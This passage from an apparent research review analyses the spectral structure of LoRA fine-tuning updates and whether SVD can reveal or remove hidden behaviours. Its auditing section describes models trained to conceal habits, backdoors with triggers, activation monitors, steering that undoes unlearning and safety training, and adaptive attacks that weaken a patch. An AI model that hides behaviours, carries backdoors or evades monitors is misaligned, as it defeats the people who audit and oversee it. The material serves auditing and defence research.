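Adam complicates the calculation because it can keep changing a parameter for a while in response to earlier gradients. Rounding errors can also leave tiny values in an empty slot. Even so, a tail could hardly accumulate, because as soon as a component became strong enough to enter the top 16, the next deletion would remove all of it, including what it had gained in earlier steps. Tail-only training therefore tests whether a model can learn while the procedure keeps deleting whatever it learns most strongly, not whether the weaker directions of a normal adapter are useful for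 learning.

The same reasoning changes how to interpret the head-only result. After the first deletion, 16 slots are in use and 48 contain zeros. Under plain gradient descent, the rank can never exceed 16 again, so later projections delete nothing. Head-only training then becomes ordinary rank-16 training, except that it starts from the 16 strongest components of the first step.

The obvious control is therefore an ordinary rank-16 adapter, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. Training at such a low rank often does little harm. *LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma-2B, trained with Adam on a set of science questions, reached 63.0% at rank 4 and 64.0% at rank 16. If an ordinary rank-16 adapter learned Zhang and colleagues' tasks well, the projection procedure would be at fault rather than the missing tail.

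The starting point could slow learning considerably. With the random starting values that Liu and colleagues use, each row of A has a length of about 0.58. After Zhang and colleagues' equal split of the singular values, a component with a strength of 0.0001 has a row and a column of length 0.01. Under plain gradient descent, the update along that component would initially change more than a thousand times more slowly than before the split. Adam, which adjusts for small gradients, would reduce this gap but not remove it.

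### What rewriting does to the optimiser

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient (the first moment) and another of the squared gradient (the second moment). It divides the first by the square root of the second, so its steps are roughly the same size whether gradients are large or small.

This makes Adam sensitive to how an adapter divides its update between B and A. For example, if each factor is a single number, B = 1 and A = 1 give the same product as B = 10 and A = 0.1. If Adam lowers both numbers by 0.1, the product falls from 1 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the first case and to 9.9 × 0 = 0 in the second. Yen and colleagues prove that optimisers like Adam, which scale each entry separately, cannot in general avoid this dependence.

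Rewriting the factors during training creates another problem, because Adam's stored moments were computed for the old factors. SVD may move a component to a different slot or reverse the signs of both its directions. After a sign reversal, the stored first moment pushes the component the wrong way. With Adam's usual settings, the first moment keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so the error takes several steps to fade. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the factors after every step but do not describe what happens to the moments.

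*RefLoRA* notes that Adam's first moment can be converted to the new factors, but the second generally cannot, because Adam squares each entry separately. Its method balances the two factors at each step and then converts the result back to the original coordinates, so the moments still match. This raised LLaMA3-8B's average accuracy on eight commonsense tests from 80.8% to 85.7%. Balancing the factors is therefore not harmful in itself, provided the moments stay aligned.

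Methods that restart LoRA factors during training also have to deal with the optimiser's old moments. *ReLoRA* (2023) discards part of the optimiser's state at each restart, then raises the learning rate from zero over 50 to 100 steps to stop training from diverging. *AROMA* (2025) discards 99.9% of the state, because the moments would steer the new factors back towards directions already learned. The optimiser has time to recover between these occasional restarts, but not when a projection follows every step.

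A control that decomposed and rewrote the full adapter after every step, without deleting anything, would measure the effect of the rewriting alone. If accuracy dropped, the rewriting would explain at least part of the head-only failure.

Another option is to restrict each new step instead of the accumulated update. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) did this with small image classifiers, separating the directions in which the loss curves most sharply from the rest. The loss stopped falling when training used only the sharp directions, but it fell as in normal training when those directions were removed, although training could then become unstable at high learning rates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same pattern when several machines trained copies of a model and periodically combined them.

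The results show that a model can still learn when these dominant directions are removed from every step, provided that the procedure leaves earlier progress intact. The directions come from the curvature of the loss, not from the SVD of an update, so the results do not show that a LoRA tail can learn.

### Training on shuffled preferences

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the head forms from changes that are consistent across many training examples, while changes that apply to few examples or conflict with each other stay in the tail. If so, inconsistent training data should disrupt the head. To test this, they trained on both task mixes again after corrupting 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. In each corrupted example, they kept the prompt but replaced the preferred and rejected answers with those from another random example. They kept the test questions the same.

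| Version | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1388 | 0.0675 | 0.2938 |
| Run-Direct, 0% | 0.2775 | 0.1150 | 0.5063 |
| Run-Direct, 25% | 0.1613 | 0.0550 | 0.4238 |
| Run-Direct, 50% | 0.0850 | 0.0075 | 0.2300 |
| Run-Direct, 100% | 0.0950 | 0.0363 | 0.2475 |
| Run-Deliberate, 0% | 0.3250 | 0.0663 | 0.5650 |
| Run-Deliberate, 25% | 0.2425 | 0.0525 | 0.3863 |
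| Run-Deliberate, 50% | 0.2100 | 0.0663 | 0.4463 |
| Run-Deliberate, 100% | 0.0313 | 0.0200 | 0.2238 |

Complete corruption unsurprisingly left both models worse than the base model on all three tests, because the training rewarded answers to other questions. The two task mixes differed most at 50% corruption, where Run-Direct had fallen below the base model but Run-Deliberate kept 38% of its in-distribution gain and 56% of its TRAP gain.

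Zhang and colleagues note that the damage does not grow in proportion to the corruption. They also say that Run-Deliberate's out-of-distribution performance weakens at intermediate corruption levels, but its score at 50% equals its uncorrupted score. Run-Direct did slightly better at 100% corruption than at 50% on every test, and Run-Deliberate did better on TRAP at 50% than at 25%. Each setting was run only once, so these reversals may reflect differences between training runs rather than the corruption.

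The experiment shows that the model learns the tasks only when the preferences match their prompts, but it does not test the proposed explanation of the head. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how corruption changed the strength of the head, the size of the tail or the effective rank, and they acknowledge that their evidence is "behavioral rather than spectrally closed".

Altaf's experiment gives a reason to doubt this explanation, since randomly swapping preferences left the spectrum and the directions nearly unchanged. But the experiment used full-parameter training and a different kind of corruption, so LoRA adapters trained on mismatched pairs may behave differently. Decomposing the six corrupted adapters would help show whether the explanation is right and require no further training.

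## Can the decomposition reveal or remove an unwanted behaviour?

Someone who downloads an adapter may want to know whether it does anything its description omits. SVD could help to reveal hidden behaviour, predict from the weights how badly the model will behave, or remove the behaviour. The evidence is strongest for revealing behaviour, especially for flagging the inputs that trigger it. Prediction has worked only among adapters that one researcher made in very similar ways. Researchers have suppressed trained behaviour by changing a model's activations (the vectors it computes) while it runs, but deleting singular components from an adapter has at best removed a model's training to conceal a habit, not the habit itself.

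### Models trained to hide a habit

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for testing auditing methods. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some agree with users who are wrong, some quietly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

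A rank-64 LoRA adapter gives each model its behaviour. Half the models learned from transcripts of 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These documents describe the behaviour but contain no demonstrations of it.

Many of the models then admitted their habit when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore froze the first adapter, trained a second one against confessing, and added the two together. For half the models, they used supervised fine-tuning on answers with the confessions edited out. For the rest, they used KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, with the original confessions as the bad ones.

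In the benchmark's own audits, an AI investigator chats with a model and then makes ten guesses about the model's habit. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which had a second AI model write many passages for the audited model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

### Cutting the adapters to rank 1

SVD rank truncation is a simpler method tested on the same benchmark. It keeps only the strongest singular component of every update. The result is loaded on the base model, which then answers 15 questions that invite it to confess. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses. Over nine repetitions, the success rates were 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for models trained on transcripts.

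In one example, the model favoured Anthropic researchers. With the full adapter, it made only a bland remark about hedging too much. With the adapter reduced to rank 1, it said it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as different people.

The results for document-trained models look better than those of the benchmark's best tool, which reached 86.6% or 82.6% on such models, depending on how they were trained not to confess. But Sheshadri and colleagues used a different investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and their main results are for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while the developers show the spectrum of an adapter for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Unlike the chat-based tools, truncation also requires the base model's weights.

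The most useful control would be to put the same 15 questions to the full adapters and have GPT-5 guess from those answers. The developers do not report this, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from truncation rather than from the questions and the investigator. Running the audit on the base model alone would also help, because ten guesses can include common faults that any model might have. The audits most often found habits such as deferring to users and encouraging emotional attachment. They did poorly on habits that appear only in special contexts, such as slipping messages into synthetic training data.

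Even a successful audit shows only that the truncated model describes its habit. The developers did not measure whether it still behaves that way.

### How truncation could separate a habit from its concealment

The developers suggest that the strongest component of each update holds the habit, while the weaker ones hold the training against confession. In the document-trained adapter they examined, most stable ranks were between 1 and 2, so the strongest component usually had at least half of the squared norm. They call their explanation speculative because they know of no strong theoretical reason for training to put different behaviours into different singular components.

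This table uses small matrices to show what the explanation requires. In each row, the model contains the sum of a habit update and a concealment update.

| Habit | Concealment | Sum | Sum cut to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[3, 0], [0, 0]] | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | [[3, 0], [0, 1]] | [[3, 0], [0, 0]], the habit alone |
| [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | [[0, 0], [0, 3]] | [[1, 0], [0, 3]] | [[0, 0], [0, 3]], the concealment alone |
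| [[3, 0], [0, 0]] | [[0, 0], [1, 0]] | [[3, 0], [1, 0]] | [[3, 0], [1, 0]], both |

Truncation isolates the habit only if the habit's update is the stronger of the two and the updates use different directions. In the last row, the updates share an input direction, so their sum already has rank 1 and truncation removes nothing.

The benchmark may favour the method because the habit and its concealment come from separately trained adapters. They might be harder to separate in a model that learned both in a single training run. Loading the weaker components without the strongest one would test the developers' claim directly. If they are right, the resulting model should be reluctant to confess but not have the habit.

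### Why transcript-trained models are harder to audit

The developers offer two explanations for the gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models. One is that document-trained models know more about their own habit, because the documents describe it while the transcripts only demonstrate it. Before any training against confession, document-trained models confessed in 59% of responses and transcript-trained models in 10.5%. Truncation can at best return a model to its state before that training.

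This is plausible, but a low confession rate does not by itself explain a low success rate. If each of the 15 answers independently had a 10.5% chance of containing a confession, at least one would appear in about 81% of audits. The explanation works only if confessions are also concentrated in a few of the models, or if the 15 questions elicit confessions less often than those behind the 10.5% figure.

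The other explanation is that transcript-trained adapters have flatter spectra, with higher stable ranks, so the strongest component may not capture the habit cleanly. Asking the transcript-trained models the 15 questions before they are trained against confession would help separate the two explanations. If GPT-5 could identify the habit from those answers but not after truncation, a lack of self-knowledge would not be the main obstacle.

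The length of training may matter too. Sheshadri and colleagues trained for one pass over the data in batches of eight, or 5,000 steps for the documents and 750 for the transcripts, at the same learning rate. So the document-trained habit may be stronger relative to its concealment, as in the first row of the table. Comparing the norms of the two adapters before adding them would show whether it is.

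The transcript result may be more relevant to real audits, because a developer is unlikely to have trained a model on thousands of documents that describe the model's hidden habit.

### An adapter with many habits

The same audit found none of another adapter's 52 habits at rank 1 and three at ranks 2 and 3. All 52 exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. One such flaw is giving higher scores to numbers with a decimal place, even in advice to do "15.0 push-ups".

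The investigator found no more habits at rank 3 than at rank 2, but the higher rank helped identify their common cause. The phrase "reward model" appeared once in the model's answers at rank 2 and three times at rank 3, where the investigator first connected the habits to reward models.

The developers acknowledge that a benchmark with one habit per model suits rank-1 truncation particularly well. In a real audit, nobody knows in advance how many habits the model has.

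### Singular directions as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do not rely on the model to describe itself. Their method, WeightWatch, monitors the model's activations for unusual movement along the directions that fine-tuning changed most. It works as follows:

1. In each block, subtract the base model's attention output and feed-forward down matrices from the fine-tuned ones.
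2. Decompose both differences and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, which gives 40 directions per block.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations, and record the lowest and highest cosine between the tokens' vectors and each direction.
4. Flag any later input that takes a token outside one of these ranges.

In the running 2 × 2 example, the strongest output direction is (1, 3)/√10. A token vector of (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.6 with it. If the cosine on ordinary conversations had always been between −0.2 and 0.5, a monitor would flag this token because 0.6 is outside that range.

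The method needs no examples of the bad behaviour, and its false alarms become rarer with use. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new highest or lowest value for a given direction, so the chance of any false alarm across t directions is at most about 2t/n. This assumes that new conversations resemble the old ones.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on backdoored models, which behave normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger, and then comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that the method flagged, first from the prompt alone and then by the end of the model's answer.

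| Training | Trigger | From the prompt | By the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several phrases together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | A stated year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A topic | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Any of several phrases | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full-parameter | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
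| Full-parameter | Two phrases together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full-parameter | Either of two phrases | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

These results are very good except for the 66.7%, which the paper's summary leaves out when it gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine setups. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. But when they trained a similar model with invented trigger words, the rates rose only to 52.5% and 69.7%, so common words can explain only part of the problem.

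Detection also depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor. An earlier set of full-parameter models, trained on a small dataset of uneven quality, often wrote incoherent text. When the trigger was two phrases together, the method flagged 38% of triggered prompts before the model answered, compared with 100% after retraining on better data.

Subtracting the base model also matters. For the five models with reinforcement-learning backdoors, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned matrices without subtracting the base weights. This caught every triggered prompt for two of the models but only 7% for another, with false alarms on about 10% of ordinary conversations. An attacker who knows the method could exploit this by shuffling the order of the model's internal dimensions. The model would behave the same, but subtracting the base model would no longer isolate what training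 changed. However, the shuffled weights would differ from the base model's by a suspiciously large amount, so a simple check of the difference's norm could expose the shuffling.

### Finding out what a model learned

An alarm flags a suspicious input but doesn't show what the model learned. To find that out, Zhong and Raghunathan ran three ordinary chat models on a million conversations and collected the conversations with the most extreme cosines for each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised, in at most ten words, what these conversations had in common.

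For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions had summaries that mentioned emojis, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. To check whether Qwen used emojis more often, Zhong and Raghunathan gave each model 50 prompts for which emojis would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This is good evidence that the decomposition can reveal a behaviour, since the test confirmed the habit suggested by the directions.

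However, the directions do not reflect everything in the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan sampled OLMo's training sets and found political content in 3.7% of the supervised examples and 1.7% of the preference data, yet none of OLMo's summaries mentioned politics. They argue that training on a topic need not change behaviour much. A more serious limit for auditing is that the method can only find behaviour that occurs in the supplied conversations, so it cannot find a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

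### Identifying the training objective

Auditing would be cheaper if the weights alone were enough. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this with 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All had rank 8 and changed only the query and value matrices. They included:

- ten healthy adapters, trained with SFT on answers that people had preferred;
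- eight adapters trained with DPO on reversed harmlessness preferences, so that the model learned to favour the more harmful answer;
- six adapters trained with DPO on reversed helpfulness preferences;
- ten adapters constructed without training, by writing a difference between activations directly into B and A.

The other four came from a pilot. For every matrix, Paul calculated measures of magnitude, such as the Frobenius norm, and of shape, such as stable rank and effective rank. Paul also measured direction by comparing the adapter's leading output directions with those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier then learned to tell the kinds of adapter apart.

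The results are reported as AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Using all the measures, the classifier reached an AUC of 1.00 for each of the six pairings of healthy, reversed-harmlessness, reversed-helpfulness and constructed refusal adapters.

Magnitude alone could not identify the objective. In a preliminary test with six DPO adapters, the shape measures separated the two objectives perfectly, but the magnitude measures had an AUC of 0.275. The norms grew with the number of training steps and were the same for both objectives at the same step.

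Averages over the whole adapter can fail to distinguish an unhealthy adapter even from healthy ones. After 600 DPO steps, one pilot adapter's average norm, stable rank and effective rank were all within 4% of the healthy values, although its behaviour had changed more than that of any other pilot adapter. The classifier used separate values for each layer, so it could still recognise this adapter.

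In the main experiment, the classifier gave direction measures about ten times the weight of shape measures and 30 times the weight of magnitude measures. These ratios are meaningful only if the measures were on comparable scales.

Perfect scores in such a narrow setting are weaker evidence than they look. All the healthy adapters used SFT and all the trained harmful ones used DPO, so a classifier could separate them by recognising the training method. The right comparison would be with healthy adapters trained with DPO on the original preferences.

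The comparison between reversed harmlessness and reversed helpfulness avoids this problem, since both used DPO with the same settings. But each objective had its own set of 200 examples, and adapters trained for the same objective differed from one another mainly in the number of training steps. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the examples rather than the objective. This is a real concern because Altaf found that randomly swapping preferences left an update's directions almost unchanged.

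The test for this pair also had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The value matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.83, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.00.

The classifier, trained on healthy and DPO adapters, failed completely on constructed adapters, which were made a different way. It rated every constructed adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter. The constructed adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so they are a poor stand-in for a working attack. Still, a monitor trained with DPO adapters as its only unhealthy examples could evidently classify a badly damaged model as safe.

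### Predicting harmful compliance

Paul then measured how often the models complied with 330 harmful requests, using a small safety model as the judge. Average compliance was 11.2% for healthy adapters, 15.3% for reversed helpfulness and 26.6% for reversed harmlessness. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

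The score was nearly binary, at about 0.001 for healthy adapters and about 0.999 for all the DPO adapters, even though reversed helpfulness barely raised compliance. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between healthy and DPO adapters, and is of little use for judging how harmful a particular DPO adapter is.

Magnitude was more useful for judging severity. Among the reversed-harmlessness adapters, the Frobenius norm had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harmful compliance. The number of training steps correlated almost as strongly, at 0.986, so the norm may only reflect how long the adapter trained. The norm might still help an auditor who knew the objective but not the length of training. Paul calls the result exploratory, and it was not among the hypotheses registered before the experiment.

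There is evidence of prediction for only one small model and one family of training runs, so an auditor could not yet rely on such predictions for an adapter of unknown origin.

### Suppressing a behaviour while the model runs

WeightWatch can also intervene when it raises an alarm. For a token vector a and a flagged direction u of length 1, it replaces a with

a − (a·u)u,

which removes the part of a that lies along u. In the running example, this changes (3, 1) to (2.4, −0.8), which is at right angles to (1, 3). The intervention is a form of steering, the general name for changing a model's activations as it runs. It leaves the weights alone.

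Zhong and Raghunathan tried steering on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic or the ability to answer certain questions. For backdoors, they tested only whether the system could flag and reject triggered prompts. The successful steering results therefore show how to undo safety training, the opposite of what a defender would want, but the experiments still test whether singular directions can control a trained behaviour.

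Zephyr-RMU is a model whose developers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It tends to answer questions on these topics with nonsense. The table gives its percentage accuracy on tests of hazardous knowledge and on MMLU.

| Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| After unlearning | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Steering, 0.94% false alarms | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 |
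| Steering, 8.54% false alarms | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 |

At the higher false-alarm rate, steering restored 77% of the accuracy lost in biology and 39% of that lost in cybersecurity. (The paper mistakenly describes these as shares of the original performance.) At the lower rate, it restored 26% and 20%. Much of the recovery therefore came from narrowing the normal ranges so that the system intervened more often.

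Steering also overcame a model's training to block harmful answers. Attacks that supplied the first words of a compliant answer succeeded 82% of the time with steering, compared with a reported 0% for this type of attack without it. The model's general abilities barely changed.

Steering failed on a model that had been trained on altered facts to forget Harry Potter. Asked about the giant spider Aragog, the steered model named the right series but gave the wrong author and placed the spider on an invented planet. The method had flagged 91% of answers to questions about the forgotten material, so removing a direction may not undo a trained behaviour even when the direction can be used to detect it.

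### Patching a backdoored adapter

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against backdoored adapters that does not use SVD. It starts from the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The method calculates this direction at each layer, with and without the suspect adapter, and compares the results. In an example on Llama-3.1-8B, a clean mathematics adapter turned the direction moderately, and five backdoored adapters turned it much further. The comparison requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it shows only that refusal has been disturbed, not what the backdoor does.

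The patch adds a fixed vector to the model's activations in each of the last eight layers. The larger part of this vector points along the base model's refusal direction, and the smaller part points along the suspect model's deviation from that direction. For example, if the base direction is (1, 0) and the suspect model's is (0.6, 0.8), the deviation points along (0, 1). With the default strengths of 1.1 and 0.6, the patch adds (1.1, 0.6). The patch leaves the base weights and the adapter unchanged.

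Huo and colleagues trained adapters on GSM8K with 5% poisoned examples. The table gives averages over five kinds of backdoor.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

On these adapters, the patch worked much better than fine-tuning or pruning, which left average attack success at 72% or higher. But between 39% and 50% of attacks still worked after patching, so the patch partly suppressed the behaviour but did not remove it. The patch was less effective on adapters trained on commonsense questions, where average attack success was between 42% and 71%.

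Building the patch for Llama-3-8B took 14.8 seconds and a peak of 22.9 GB of graphics memory, with no retraining. The patch lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of one to two percentage points, but adding the vectors to the middle layers, or to all layers, reduced accuracy to zero.

Because the patch pushes every input towards refusal, it may work by making the model more cautious in general, without affecting the backdoor specifically. The mathematics scores show that the patch does not make the model refuse arithmetic. A better test for general caution would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about storing household chemicals safely.

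An attacker who anticipates the defence can also weaken it. Huo and colleagues trained new backdoored adapters with a penalty for rotating the refusal direction. The patch had reduced attack success by 56% in relative terms against the earlier adapters, but reduced it by only 22% against the new ones.

As with WeightWatch's steering, the trained weights still contain the unwanted behaviour, so anyone who loads the adapter without the patch gets the backdoor back. A permanent repair would have to change the adapter itself. One way to try this with SVD is to delete one component at a time from a backdoored adapter and measure attack success and ordinary accuracy after each deletion.

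## Do the results hold across model families and training regimes?

Zhang and colleagues studied the shape of LoRA updates in many more settings than the function of the head and tail. They compared spectra in 12 settings, combining three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B), two training methods (DPO and GRPO) and two kinds of data (synthetic preferences and preferences derived from benchmarks). But they used only DPO and the same two task mixes when they loaded the head or tail alone, exchanged them, or trained with only one of them.

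For each of the 12 settings, they plotted the singular values at an early checkpoint and at the end of training. The final spectrum always had a more pronounced head than the early one and kept a visible tail, though its steepness varied. They report effective ranks only for the separate reference run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so it is hard to tell how much the settings differ. All 12 used LoRA, and none used SFT.

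This shape may not be specific to learning preferences, since the spectrum barely changed when Altaf randomly swapped half of the preferences in a DPO dataset.

Two updates with the same spectrum can also work differently. For example, [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, 3]] both have singular values 3 and 1, but if every input points along (1, 0), the first acts only through its head and the second only through its tail. The 12 plots therefore do not show that the head does the same thing in Llama as in Qwen, or after GRPO as after DPO. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully transfer to full-parameter training, larger training pipelines or open-ended tasks.

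### One component can be enough after reinforcement learning

Cai and colleagues tested performance much more widely, using full-parameter training. They kept only the strongest singular component of each matrix's update, scaled it up to match the full update's norm and added it to the base model. When the updates came from reinforcement learning, the resulting models kept an average of 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance.

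The paper is inconsistent about how many models and algorithms the results cover. The count is eight models and seven algorithms in the abstract, but 13 models and ten algorithms in the introduction. The seven appear to be five reinforcement-learning algorithms plus SFT and distillation, which were comparisons and did not show the effect. The ten listed in the appendix also include DPO, a second kind of distillation and a self-play method. The evidence for the effect therefore comes from six of the ten algorithms, all of them reinforcement learning.

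Cai and colleagues calculate the 99.17% figure by dividing the cut model's accuracy by the fully trained model's, although the abstract describes it as a share of the performance gain. This ratio can be high even if a model has learned little. After 5% of its training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 62.25% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 80.95% at the end, so its relative accuracy was 77%.

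An experiment with Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, avoids this problem because the model started out very weak. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play against itself. Its win rate against a Gemini model rose from 3% after 5% of the training to 65% at the end. When they kept only the strongest component of each update, the final model still won 62% of its games, so those components contained nearly all of the improvement.

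Good evidence also suggests that the result holds across model families. AlphaRL, a method from Cai and colleagues, tracks the strongest component over the first part of training, fits a straight line to its path and extends the line to predict the final component. The table shows results for five models trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The scores are averages over six reasoning tests, recalculated from the individual scores because some of the printed averages are slightly wrong.

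| Starting model | After 40% of training | Predicted component alone | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 54.2 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 53.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Llama 8B, after SFT | 51.1 | 56.4 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The predicted models have only one component per matrix, yet they come close to the fully trained models in all three families. This is less impressive as a forecast, because AlphaRL sets its target using the fully trained model's accuracy, which a developer would not know in advance.

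The first component was enough on its own, but Cai and colleagues also loaded other components individually, and several of the stronger ones improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first. In Zhang and colleagues' plug-in test, by contrast, the head and tail behaved more as if both were needed.

### Comparing five kinds of training

Cai and colleagues' comparison of five training methods comes closest to varying only the training objective. Both kinds of distillation train a student model to imitate a teacher. In offline distillation, the student learns from answers the teacher has already written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives feedback on every token.

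The last four columns of the table appear to give accuracy on MATH-500 as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training | Average update norm | Strongest component's share of the norm | Strongest component | Top 1% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25 | 71.5 | 88.25 | 93.25 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4 | 64.5 | 80.25 | 89.25 |
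| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5 | 3 | 12.25 | 46.75 |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 23.25 |

DPO falls between reinforcement learning and SFT. However, without the base model's score, we cannot tell whether 62.25% means the component preserves part of the gain or leaves the model worse than before training.

The size of the update fits the ranking much better than the concentration of its spectrum does, since a larger norm goes with a lower score in every row. Concentration does not explain the ranking, because the strongest component has a larger share of the norm after offline distillation than after DPO but preserves far less accuracy.

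Norm matching could produce this pattern. It multiplies the strongest component by about five for DAPO and 13 for SFT. Because the SFT update is about a thousand times as large, putting all its strength into one direction disturbs the model much more than it does for DAPO. The score of 2.5% may therefore mean that the amplified component broke the model, not that it contained nothing useful. Loading the SFT component at several lower strengths would help settle this.

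Amplification cannot explain why the SFT model loses more than half its accuracy in the last column, where only the weakest 10% of the components are removed. Those components have at most 10% of the squared norm, so norm matching increases the rest by at most about 5%. One possible reason for the loss is that the reconstruction leaves out changes to other parameters. Cai and colleagues found that SFT and offline distillation shifted the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, much more than reinforcement learning did. They do not mention restoring these shifts in the models with components removed. Testing a reconstruction with all the components would show whether the loss comes from removing components or from something else.

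The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of the training objective. Four of the five methods apparently started from Qwen3-8B-Base, but each used a different dataset, and SFT used ten times the learning rate of DAPO. The fifth, offline distillation, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### On-policy distillation

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* compares on-policy distillation and SFT under more closely matched conditions. Both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, used the same teacher, and drew questions from the same dataset. For each attention and feed-forward matrix, the paper keeps the strongest 1% of the update's components and rescales them to the full update's norm. In this model, 1% is 16 components for most matrices and three for the key and value matrices.

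The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.17% | 24.38% |
| On-policy distillation, full update | 39.38% | 27.08% |
| On-policy distillation, top 1% | 41.46% | 27.50% |
| SFT, full update | 38.33% | 28.96% |
| SFT, top 1% | 1.67% | 1.46% |

The top 1% recovers 120% of the gain from on-policy distillation on AIME 2024 and 115% on AIME 2025, but keeping only the top 1% almost completely disables the SFT model. The 115% is a rough estimate, because each test has only 30 problems with 16 answers per problem. On AIME 2025, the full update adds 13 correct answers out of 480 and the top 1% adds 15. The SFT model's collapse is far too large to be chance.

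The two updates also differ greatly in size and in how concentrated they are in their strongest components. The distillation update's norm is 0.0488% of the starting model's, while the SFT update's is 0.8280%, about 17 times as large. The median stable rank is 9.15 for distillation and 46.48 for SFT. In a typical distillation matrix, the strongest 16 components (the head) hold 28.69% of the squared norm, compared with 15.34% for SFT. Norm matching therefore amplifies the distillation head by a factor of about 1.9 and the SFT head by about 2.6. The SFT head is also much larger before this amplification.

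Some of this difference may come from the training settings. SFT used ten times the learning rate of distillation and made three passes through its data instead of one. An SFT run with the lower learning rate and a single pass would show whether a small SFT update keeps its effect after the cut.

As with Zhang and colleagues' work, the evidence about shape is broader than the evidence about function. The paper compares 13 pairs of models before and after training, including models that process images and one trained to act as an agent:

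| Training | Number of pairs | Update norm as a share of the starting model's | Median stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 7 | 0.04–0.17% | 7–20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.04–0.50% | 12–17 |
| SFT or offline distillation | 3 | 0.72–11.94% | 28–83 |

But it tests the effect of the top 1% on only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, with one teacher.

The result also differs from Cai and colleagues' result for the same kind of training, on-policy distillation. Their top 1% kept only 64.5% of the full model's accuracy on MATH-500, while the top 1% in the AIME experiment slightly exceeded the full model's accuracy on both tests. Knowing the kind of training is therefore not enough to predict what a cut will do.

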